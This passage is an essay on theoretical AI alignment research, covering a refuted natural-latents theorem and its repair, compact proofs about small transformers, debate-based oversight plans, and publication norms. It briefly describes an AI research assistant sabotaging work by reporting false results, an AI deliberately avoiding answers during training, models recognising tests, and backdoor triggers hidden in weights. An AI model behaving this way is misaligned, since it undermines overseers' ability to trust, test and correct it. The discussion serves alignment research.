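After resampling, we have to ask how well someone who knows only whether there is a fire can predict the guess. On days with a fire they do as well as anyone, because they know that the alarm is sounding. On days without one, they give a guess of "fire" a probability of about s/2, since false alarms are so rare. But when there is a false alarm the true probability is 1/2, which is 1/s times higher. The logarithm of that ratio enters the error, which comes to about

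(s/2) × (ln(1/s) + 0.31)

If fires happen on one day in a million, the new error is about 5 times the old one, which is within the theorem's limit. At one day in 10¹² it is about 10 times the old one, and the theorem is false. At one in 10²⁴ it is 20 times. Both errors shrink as fires become rarer, but the ratio grows without limit, because ln(1/s) does. (The theorem also required every combination of values to have some positive probability. Giving the impossible combinations a small enough probability barely changes these figures.)

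The mistake was to combine the shrinking with the approximation. The approximation is good when P/Q is close to 1 for each outcome, and shrinking doesn't bring that ratio any closer to 1. For example, an outcome might have a probability of one in a million under P and one in ten billion under Q, so that P is 10,000 times Q. D is then about 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, while the approximation gives about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. If we make both probabilities a thousand times smaller, D and the approximation also become about a thousand times smaller, so the approximation is as bad as before.

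### How readers missed it

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, nearly found the problem soon after the theorem appeared. He commented that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and made him somewhat suspicious, though everything else made sense to him. Wentworth agreed that it felt like a powerful technique and explained how he had come up with it, and the discussion ended there. In the comments on the follow-up theorem, readers mostly offered congratulations and asked what it meant. One posted a summary after reading only the introductory recap.

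Gillen and Alfred Harwood had meanwhile started a project on natural latents to get experience with the proofs. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they decided to work through the new proof and improve its bound, and found the flaw after about 20 hours. Gillen said later, in the discussion of the resampling theorem, that they had gone through the whole proof and felt confident of every step. They then ran a numerical search for evidence that the factor of 9 could be lower, but found a case where it was above 10. Gillen was sure this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in his code.

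Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own search and had also attributed them to rounding, a natural explanation because the violations involve probabilities so small that ordinary computer arithmetic handles them badly. The worst ratio they reported was about 8, which seemed to support the proof. Gillen and Harwood switched to software that calculates to any number of digits, found a bug in that too, and switched again.

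In October they posted the counterexample with a diagnosis of the faulty step. Wentworth and Lorell first answered that the disputed term might be harmless, since it goes to zero as the errors shrink. But the terms they had kept go to zero just as fast. Wentworth and Lorell soon accepted the objection and made the counterexample more extreme. In one family of cases, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the two old ones approaches 5(r + 1)/11, where r can be as large as you like. They tried r = 20 million, for which the formula gives about nine million. By then they thought it more than 80 percent likely that this was a fatal flaw for a "pretty big chunk" of their theory.

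So the exact statement did not prompt anyone to check it. The theorem was treated as proved for almost two months, until two people, one of them on a research grant, happened to choose it as an exercise and refuted it. Once they started, though, exactness helped them a great deal, because they knew that any ratio above 9 would disprove the claim. If the claim had been only that resampling roughly preserves redundancy, a ratio of 10 would have been easy to dismiss, and perhaps a much larger one too.

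### What survived, and the repair

Because the results were proofs, it was also possible to work out which of them depended on the bad step. The follow-up theorem did. The main theorems of *Natural Latents* did not, since they concern deterministic latents and their proofs involve no resampling. The central one amounts to an inequality. If M is any latent and R is something we can read off either part, then

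H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

H(R | M) is the uncertainty about R that remains once we know M. I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information the parts still share once we know M, so it is zero if M mediates perfectly. In the coin example, let M be the coin's exact bias and R the more common result in the first batch. The first two terms on the right are zero. The last is about 0.06 bits, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. So once we know the bias, at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority remain.

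The theorem is about translation between minds. If Alice's latent is natural, and Bob uses any latent that accounts for the connections between the same parts, then Bob's latent approximately determines Alice's. Because of the error, this result is no longer known to cover stochastic latents. *Natural Latents* had claimed that considering only deterministic latents lost no generality, but it now carries a note that the proof of that claim failed.

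Wentworth and Lorell posted updates on the repair. They conjectured that if you force a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then mediation, the total error is at most a constant times the sum of the separate errors. They hoped that something similar would hold for other chains of conditions, but Lorell soon refuted the most general version numerically. After an evening of working with a language model, they had a proof for the special case in which the two redundancy conditions are applied one after the other, with a constant of 1. This slightly raised the poster's estimate of how useful such models are.

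The fire alarm example shows why the lemma did not restore the resampling theorem. The lemma averages the error over the original distribution, in which nobody says "fire" on a day without a fire. The resampling theorem averages over the new distribution, in which people do, and the problem arises on those days.

On 31 October Lorell proved a version of the theorem with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

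JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

M is always at least half of P, so P/M is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. A wrong guess of "fire" now adds a limited amount to the error each day it happens, however rare such days are. The square root of JS also obeys the triangle inequality, so the three-step argument works without approximation. If both original redundancy errors are ε, the new one is at most (2√ε + √ε)², which is 9ε again. The new theorem also covers mediation.

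Lorell was not sure that the replacement for the Kullback–Leibler divergence was the right measure. The divergence has a well-understood meaning, roughly how much is lost by modelling the world with the wrong distribution, and the replacement looked somewhat ad hoc to him. Mathematicians commonly change a definition until the theorem is true, and this often leads to better definitions. In alignment, it also raises the question of whether the new definition still fits the real system.

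### The claim about deterministic latents

The larger theorem still had no proof in its original form, but there was good evidence that it was true. Harwood pointed out that two deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, which satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error equal to the mutual information between X₁ and X₂. The other copies X₁ or X₂, which satisfies mediation perfectly but is hard to determine from the variable it doesn't copy. The constant works well when the variables are nearly independent, and the copy when they are nearly identical. In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood reported that in all their numerical searches the best deterministic latent had less than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They almost had a proof for the case of two variables that each take two values equally often.

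They hoped to prove the rest by showing that whenever the constant and the copies all do badly, every stochastic latent must do fairly badly too. A commenter refuted this with two strings of 20 binary digits whose first ten digits are the same and whose other digits are independent coin tosses. The ten shared digits are a natural latent with no error, yet the constant and the copies each have an error of ten bits. Harwood thanked the commenter for pointing it out. This time public review caught the error in the comments, probably because the example takes a minute to check, while the August proof took 20 hours.

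In August 2026, a year after the failed proof, Lorell published a proof checked in Lean. It shows that for two variables with finitely many values, there is always a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Readers later reduced the factor to 96, and one of them showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95. So the theorem that Wentworth and Lorell announced in 2025 was essentially right, apart from the size of the constant, even though the resampling step in their proof is false.

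### Proofs about a trained network

These theorems are about probability distributions in general. A proof about one particular trained network is different because it has to deal with whatever numbers training produced. The most thorough attempt to measure how much work this takes is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024). It covers 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

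Suppose the network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so we can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too many to run. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. We can therefore group the inputs, for instance by their largest number, their second largest and their last. For each group we calculate the least attention that the largest number could get and the most that everything else could interfere. If the network still gives the right answer under those conditions, we have proved it correct on the whole group with one calculation.

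If a proof handles inputs in groups and can't show that the network gets a whole group right, it has to count every input in that group as a mistake, even if the network in fact gets all of them right. Shortening a proof therefore tends to make its bound less tight. A proof that checks every input gives the true accuracy, while a shorter one gives a lower figure that is still guaranteed. If the proof is too crude, that figure may be too low to be useful.

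Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of understanding, and compared the length of the proofs with the accuracy they guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of the network gave tighter bounds. Proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, so a researcher who has misunderstood the network will find out.

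That happened when Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. They could not get a useful bound from previously published explanations of such networks alone, and had to find structure that the earlier work had missed. With their own explanation, they proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. But the networks were still tiny, and trying every input meant checking only 14,400 cases, one for each ordered pair of the 120 possible rearrangements.

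The networks in the 2024 paper have a single layer and lack several parts that language models have. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying the chosen number to the output. They say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### Why the bounds get loose

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies *compounding structureless errors* as the main obstacle. An explanation accounts for most of what a layer does and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. Suppose the remainder consists of 10,000 small contributions of 0.01, some positive and some negative. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1. A proof can't rest on the assumption that they are unrelated. Unless each contribution is checked individually, the bound has to allow for all of them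 having the same sign and adding up to 100. If the output feeds into another calculation of the same kind, the overestimates multiply, and after three rounds, each too pessimistic by a factor of a hundred, the bound is off by a factor of a million.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing these worst-case assumptions with typical-case heuristic guarantees, and cite ARC's work on the presumption of independence. ARC, which had supported the project, went further when it came out. It considered provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, but thought the project was a useful step towards alternatives. The kind of estimator ARC wants would put the remainder at about 1 until someone supplied a reason to think the contributions were related.

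This argument is strong if the remainder really is noise, but the evidence so far comes from networks that learned harmless tasks, where there was no reason to expect hidden behaviour. If training, or someone who tampered with it, had put a rare harmful behaviour into the part that looks like noise, a proof would still cover it, but the estimate might not. The proof would cover it because proofs allow for the worst case, which is also why they are useless for large networks.

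### Guarantees in the limit

Some groups look for guarantees that hold *in the limit*, meaning that a training method would produce the desired behaviour given unlimited training, data or computing power. They then use experiments to find out how close a real training run has come. This approach aims to keep part of the assurance of a proof without proving anything about a finished network.

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has built a plan of this kind around debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge. The plan concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case for trusting the AI has four parts:

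- Training has made it good at the debate game.
- Anything that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while people are using it, because training continues.
- The work it does can tolerate some mistakes.

Proof is well suited to establishing the link between playing well and being honest, because theorists can define the game exactly and try to prove that honest answers win when both sides play as well as possible. Experiments are needed to test whether a particular AI plays that well. Sequent, founded in 2026, also plans to combine guarantees in the limit with experiments.

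The two kinds of evidence complement each other. Suppose a theorem shows that the share of dishonest answers falls to zero as training continues, and researchers measure 8 percent after 1,000 rounds, 4 percent after 4,000 and 2 percent after 16,000. The share halves each time training quadruples, so if that continues it will reach 0.1 percent after about 6.4 million rounds. The theorem rules out the possibility that the curve levels off at, say, 1 percent for some reason nobody has thought of. But the theorem alone is compatible with any number of dishonest answers in any feasible training run, so researchers need the measurements to estimate how quickly the share falls. The deterministic latents theorem is in a similar position, since there is a proof that some constant is enough, and numerical searches suggest that the constant needed is far smaller than 96.

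But the theorem rules out only a permanent floor, so the curve could still stay flat for a billion rounds before it falls again. Ruling that out would require an explicit rate, like Kosoy's regret bounds. The theorem also assumes that training tries out enough different behaviour to find the honest strategy. An AI that deliberately avoided some kinds of answer during training would never get feedback on them, which is why the debate plan requires separate guarantees about exploration. The percentages have to come from tests, so they mean much less if the AI can recognise when it is being tested.

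## Publication, credit and careers under each standard

Wentworth and Lorell started building on the resampling theorem before any referee had read it. Mathematicians normally rely on referees to check a proof before others use it, and on publications to decide who gets credit and who gets hired. Alignment theorists can use that system for some of their work, but how much depends on the standard they are trying to meet.

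### Where the work appears

Theorems are the easiest results to publish. Appel and Kosoy published their regret bounds at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, the field's leading conference. They generalized a framework that learning theorists were already studying, so referees could judge the result without having an opinion about superintelligence. Kosoy presented delegative reinforcement learning at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. She has described physicalist superimitation mainly in online posts, and it still lacks the theorems it needs.

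ARC also has a paper of this kind, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which appeared at the 2025 Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference. In it, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a game in which an attacker secretly changes a function so that it gives a different answer on a trigger input. A defender receives the function, changed or not, and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. The researchers prove that any class of functions that is easy to learn from examples is also easy to defend, but that under a common cryptographic assumption, nobody can efficiently defend circuits in general. A function with a trigger is a bit like a model that behaves well until it sees a sign that it can safely misbehave, but a referee can check the theorems without considering this analogy.

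Estimates suit machine-learning conferences, where people expect a new method to beat an old one on some measure. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published ARC's tests on small language models at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. The 2022 paper on the presumption of independence had no estimator to test and remained a preprint. Turner's power-seeking theorems appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2021 and 2022. Acceptance there did not settle whether the theorems describe trained systems, and Turner later came to oppose applying them to such systems.

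Philosophy journals can sometimes be a place to publish a new concept. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares on functional decision theory, which was developed at MIRI. In this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Thornley's work on agents that don't resist shutdown appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. A newer journal, *Philosophy of AI* (2026), has a somewhat different focus from theoretical alignment, and its current volume includes papers on AI consciousness and on whether ChatGPT has a mind. The paper that introduced mesa-optimization is still a preprint. So is the full paper on logical induction, though a short version appeared in 2017 at a conference on rationality and knowledge.

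Publishing in a minor venue may not help a paper much. MIRI edited one of its papers for the 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence and presented another at a workshop that year. An alignment researcher later recalled hearing colleagues say that a paper from that conference series was probably not worth reading. The vault report contained proposals and failure stories but no theorems or experiments for a referee to assess, and ARC simply put it online.

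### What reviewers made of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, tried to find out how good MIRI's research was. MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The reviewers were eight outside academics and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

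Reviewers doubted the importance of the most impressive paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The two considered a program that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. If the new version must do the same for its successor, the program has to trust proofs about proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built layers of such checks in a proof assistant, using stronger assumptions about very large sets to allow more layers. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guesses that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project at once. One adviser thought it looked like the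 most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected AI to reason by heuristics rather than by proving theorems.

Another paper studied how to predict the results of computations when the answers arrive after increasingly long delays. One of two outside reviewers thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer also found several gaps in MIRI's proof but suspected that it could be repaired, and MIRI then posted clarifications. The two estimates differ so much that neither is strong evidence of how difficult the results were to derive.

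Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and an unfinished one by Kosoy that got very mixed reviews. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

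MIRI had expected a cool reception. Before the reviews, Soares gave the paper on delays an 8 percent chance of a good verdict from outsiders and said he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only 10 percent, so he was right about the general tone but wrong about which paper would do best. He published these forecasts with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), where he agrees that neither the paper on delays nor a third one, on probabilities that respect logical relationships, is very compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the two papers because their simple methods didn't fit together, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time could easily miss this, though one of the advisers noticed it and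 thought it might be the more interesting part.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares reprinted. He expected the techniques that eventually matter to have cores so simple that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have invented them. He took a hard-looking proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". The review form included a question about how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. This question makes sense under the theorem standard, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would penalize successful deconfusion.

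A group of prominent theorists with no connection to MIRI, including Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Richard Karp, had made a similar complaint in a 2008 statement on conceptual contributions. They argued that the committees of the main theory conferences gave too little weight to new concepts and too much to technical difficulty. They pointed out that a good concept often seems obvious once people have absorbed it, and argued that this should count as a success. Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, the conference where ARC published its paper on backdoors, began in 2010 partly in response to such concerns, and it asks for papers with a strong conceptual message.

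The theorists' complaint is only a partial defense of MIRI, because confused ideas can look easy too. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had predicted reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was right, the reviews couldn't show whether the work was good.

Open Philanthropy explains in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that it renewed its support early, with $3.75 million over three years, largely because a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's work. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now saw a better case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That seems a reasonable way to fund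 a long shot, and it also shows how much can depend on a single reader when a field has no settled way to judge its results.

### Keeping results private, and paying for broken ideas

A year later MIRI largely stopped publishing its new work. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that a clearer understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of an idea that is harmless to publish. It returns a lower and an upper bound, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of 2, instead of one rounded number, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. His other example was probability theory, which can't by itself recognize a cat in a picture but was central to the discovery of the machine learning that can.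 Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and that their brainstorming went further in closed rooms where everyone knew nothing would get out. They also saved time by not having to explain half-formed ideas to strangers. Soares thought strangers had no more need of such ideas than most scientists had of Faraday's notebooks. He saw little to gain from academic publishing, because he knew of no AI venue where researchers could report that they had become a bit less confused. He apologized that his own academic papers poorly explained what he had been confused about.

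MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. Less obviously, the policy also removes most of the evidence for deconfusion, because people have to hear an idea before anyone can tell whether it helps them think. In 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the research directions begun in 2017 to keep them as its main effort. Outsiders had to take this judgment on trust, as they had the earlier optimism, and could not learn much from the failure.

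In early 2022, ARC instead ran a public contest, with cash prizes, for proposals to make the AI in the vault example report honestly. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About 28 percent of the proposals earned money, though none solved the problem. ARC grouped the proposals by approach and published counterexamples to them.

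This is a sensible way to give credit under worst-case reasoning, where most progress consists of proposals that fail instructively. A journal would be unlikely to publish a training method together with the reason it doesn't work. The contest was also quick and open to people without academic positions. But ARC alone decided which failure stories were plausible, and a prize from ARC means little to a hiring committee that has never heard of the problem.

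### From a forum to a journal

The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018. Its founders said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster and more thorough peer review (quoted in an encyclopedia entry edited by Pablo, 2022).

By 2021, Adam Shimi was arguing that forum posts rarely got deep feedback and that the careful reviewing happened in private documents that readers never saw. He proposed a journal with public, signed reviews. Each submission would include an explanation of how it could help with alignment, and a separate document would cover the harm the information might do. He named *Logical Induction* and the mesa-optimization paper as work that traditional venues were unlikely to accept.

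Many of the replies were about prestige. One commenter argued that a journal can certify quality only if people already respect it, and that a weak one could make the field look bad. This commenter thought the large conferences were becoming friendlier to safety papers, and recommended waiting one and a half to three years, until more sympathetic researchers had posts at top universities. Another saw a paradox, since people often chose these subjects because academia gave no credit for them. Once a subject had earned academic prestige, they would move to a more neglected one. A former physicist wondered whether peer review was worth copying, because the only useful comment they had ever received from a referee was about a typo. Shimi then suggested a smaller scheme in which people would earn a review of their own post by reviewing someone else's.

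The first real trial came from ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment that drew about 120 people in 2024. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes the results. The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, which the organizers called "silly". Each author had to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, the organizers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a second abstract, telling readers what they would want to know before starting the paper.

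These abstracts give a franker account of a paper's value than acceptance alone could. Abram Demski wrote about which decision problems fairly test a decision theory, and when an agent that follows one particular theory would not want to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warns that people who expect new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic" and that the theorems need strong assumptions. He values the paper for clarifying a concept, because agreement on what makes a test fair could help people compare rival theories. Another paper showed which wide random neural networks behave like random functions, and used this to propose a version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. Its anonymous reviewer calls the theorem a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had judged MIRI's papers similarly, but mostly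 saw those judgments as reasons for disappointment.

The organizers went on to help launch the Alignment Journal, whose managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. They plan to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. In one version of the scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the second abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors consider roughly $3,000 a paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Many government employees and foreign students on education visas couldn't accept the money, so the editors intend to let them direct it to a charity.

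The Alignment Journal has people from several sides of the dispute on its boards. Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, are senior editors, and Christiano is an adviser. To qualify, a paper must make a claim that would still matter if you removed any particular model, dataset or benchmark from the paper. The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want failed attempts at formalization, if the authors can explain the failure, and refutations of published results. The counterexample that Gillen and Harwood posted on a forum would presumably have qualified.

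Reviewers will ask whether a paper's claims are correct, whether it advances understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors will desk-reject benchmarks with no theory behind them and interpretability results with no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also reject research-agenda essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, which could exclude much of what MIRI wrote about deconfusion. The journal began with invited papers only, and its editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It is too early to know whether reviewers from such different traditions will agree on what counts as insight.

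### Would philosophy make the journal look soft?

When the editors announced their plans for the journal, a reader asked whether they would accept very speculative philosophy, including work whose ideas were not yet clear even to its author. The reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical and lacked basic concepts, so a journal that accepted only settled ideas might miss the most important work.

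Riedel replied that a new journal in a mathematical field takes a risk if it also publishes work judged by less objective criteria, because even a slight appearance of softness, deserved or not, could hurt it early on. Riedel admitted that importance is subjective in pure mathematics too, but said that people don't always see it that way. Separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers might help, though they would be hard to get right. Riedel also said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and asked for a list of philosophical papers that could serve as models.

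The reader accepted that this was difficult and suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a predecessor of the theory that Levinstein and Soares wrote about. The reader also linked to a more exploratory series of essays as the kind of investigation the journal should have room for, but conceded that they were probably too unclear to submit.

The scope the editors later announced includes moral philosophy, decision theory and agent foundations. But they exclude the early stage the reader was asking about, since an idea that is still unclear to its author can't be precise enough to be wrong. This is probably the right choice for a journal that has to earn a reputation, though it leaves that stage of deconfusion on forums and in private conversation.

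### An older quarrel among mathematicians

Mathematicians had argued about credit for unproved work long before this. In *“Theoretical mathematics”* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn compared mathematics with physics, where some people theorize and others experiment. They suggested that in mathematics, speculation and intuition correspond to theory, and proof corresponds to experiment. They welcomed speculation, much of which was then coming from physicists, but worried that when someone gets all the credit for a result announced without a full proof, nobody has much reason to do the hard work of proving it. Other people then don't know whether they can rely on the result, and students may waste years finding out.

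Jaffe and Quinn recommended that authors write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof" whenever the proof is incomplete. They also recommended that a large share of the credit go to whoever eventually supplies the proof.

One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the aim is to help people understand mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. Early in his career he had proved many strong results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He wrote them up in the usual dense style, and within a few years people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians advised one another to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought he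 had given people answers when they wanted a way of thinking. He therefore concentrated on teaching people the background and ways of thinking they needed for three-dimensional spaces, and left many theorems for others to prove. He believed this had done more for the subject, even if it brought him fewer of what he called theorem credits.

Alignment theorists can learn from both sides. Labeling unproved claims would take little effort, and ARC already calls its main claims conjectures. Sharing credit would also reward people who check or repair other people's proofs, which they often do now out of curiosity. Thurston's experience supports the MIRI tradition's view that understanding is the real product. But his audience could test their understanding by using his ideas to prove new theorems, and most deconfusion research doesn't give its readers such a test. He was also already a Princeton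 professor who had proved his results on foliations when he decided to seek less credit for theorems.

### What a young researcher has to show

A doctoral student who works to the theorem standard can have a fairly normal career, because a regret bound counts as a result in learning theory even if the alignment programme behind it fails. But the student risks drifting towards questions that referees like. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, as Soares remembered it, left out the AI motivation entirely, and he expected this to make it harder for reviewers to see the paper's relevance. A student who leaves out the motivation for long enough may end up working on something other than alignment.

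Estimation offers even more separate problems of a manageable size. ARC's 2026 overview calls the search for estimators extremely easy to divide up. One academic could extend the results on simple networks to transformers, another could study Turing machines, and a third could take a model from condensed matter physics. Each would get a paper in a field they already know. But handling real-world data still requires too much background to hand to outsiders, though the overview suggests ARC could separate out some pieces with more work. The overview considers the question of what an AI should be aligned to the most neglected part of the agenda, and few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to think about it productively. A newcomer can therefore build a good publication record without working on the parts of the plan that may fail.

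A newcomer who uses worst-case reasoning has to impress a small number of people. A clever proposal or counterexample may win a prize or a job at an organization that already uses this method, but a university department would have little to evaluate. Publishing failure stories online was much less risky for Christiano, who was already known for developing the method of training AI from human feedback, than it would be for a student with no other record.

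Deconfusion is the hardest to turn into a career. It may take years, the answer may look obvious afterwards, and a researcher who fails may be unable to show outsiders that they did any work. Under MIRI's 2018 policy, even someone who succeeded might have had nothing public to show a later employer. Someone doing this work needs a patron, savings, or a second line of work that produces ordinary papers.

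The Alignment Journal could improve this by making a failed formalization citable and publicly explaining its value. But its editors don't allow authors to publish the same paper in another journal or conference, so a student who submits there gives up the chance to list a better-known venue on their CV. The editors will consider a substantially expanded version of a conference paper, so trying a conference first is probably safer for someone about to look for a job.

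## What a theorem is worth when machines can prove it

A student who plans a career around theorems now has to compete with machines. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) lists the solution and a public collection of manuscripts and Lean proofs that an OpenAI model produced. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

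Kosoy and others who hold the theorem standard have treated a proof as a mark of progress, and until recently proofs were hard to get. If machines make them easy to get, the standard might become much more useful, since theorists could have a precise question answered in days. But a proof might also stop being a good sign of understanding.

### Proofs that need no trust

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which works the same way no matter who wrote the proof. This is a big advantage in alignment, where researchers may come to depend on AI systems that are trying to mislead them. If such a system writes an essay arguing that its successor is safe, researchers have to worry about what it left out, but if it gives them a Lean proof of a statement they wrote themselves, they can rely on the proof once the kernel accepts it, without trusting the system.

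The obvious way to prepare is to have exact questions ready. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a December 2024 post, urged theorists to do this. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked other researchers for problems to present at an alignment theory conference and reported that ARC had already sent some.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, offers eight open problems that a mathematician can start on without knowing anything about AI safety. One comes from a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent trained to collect the coin learned to move right instead, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and trains a small network to imitate perfect play, placing the coin at random in a fraction ε of the training games. The problem is to calculate the probability,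 over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when it should go to the coin. Nobody knows the answer even for a network with two hidden neurons.

Another problem concerns programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but they would both rather cooperate than both defect. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, this rule seems circular, because each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. The theorem is that if a logical system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim. Let the claim be "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate,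 which makes the claim true. The system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove the claim.

A real program can only search for proofs up to some length k. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, which was supposed to show that two of them cooperate once k is large enough. Levine asks how large k must be. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, found a gap in Critch's proof while checking this question for Levine, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized the theory of such programs in Lean and solved the open problem of what happens when two particular proof-based programs meet. Some outcomes depend on unsolved questions about the length of proofs, and the Lean theorem states that dependence explicitly.

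### Machines answer a question of Kosoy's

Kosoy's own work is the best test so far. She wants algorithms that predict a sequence quickly and make few mistakes if the sequence has a short description. One kind of description builds a sequence by interleaving shorter ones, as abc and 123 make a1b2c3. Another kind lists a few symbols and copies the rest from earlier in the sequence, for instance by putting every second symbol of one stretch at every third position of a later one. Kosoy had a reasonably fast predictor whose number of mistakes is limited by the size of the shortest copying description. Nobody had one that did as well for interleaving descriptions.

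The same predictor would work for both if copying descriptions were never much larger than interleaving ones. For a sequence x of length n, let C(x) be the size of its smallest copying description and Z(x) the size of its smallest interleaving description. Kosoy proved that C(x) is at most a constant times n^(1/3) × Z(x), and asked whether anyone could reduce the factor n^(1/3).

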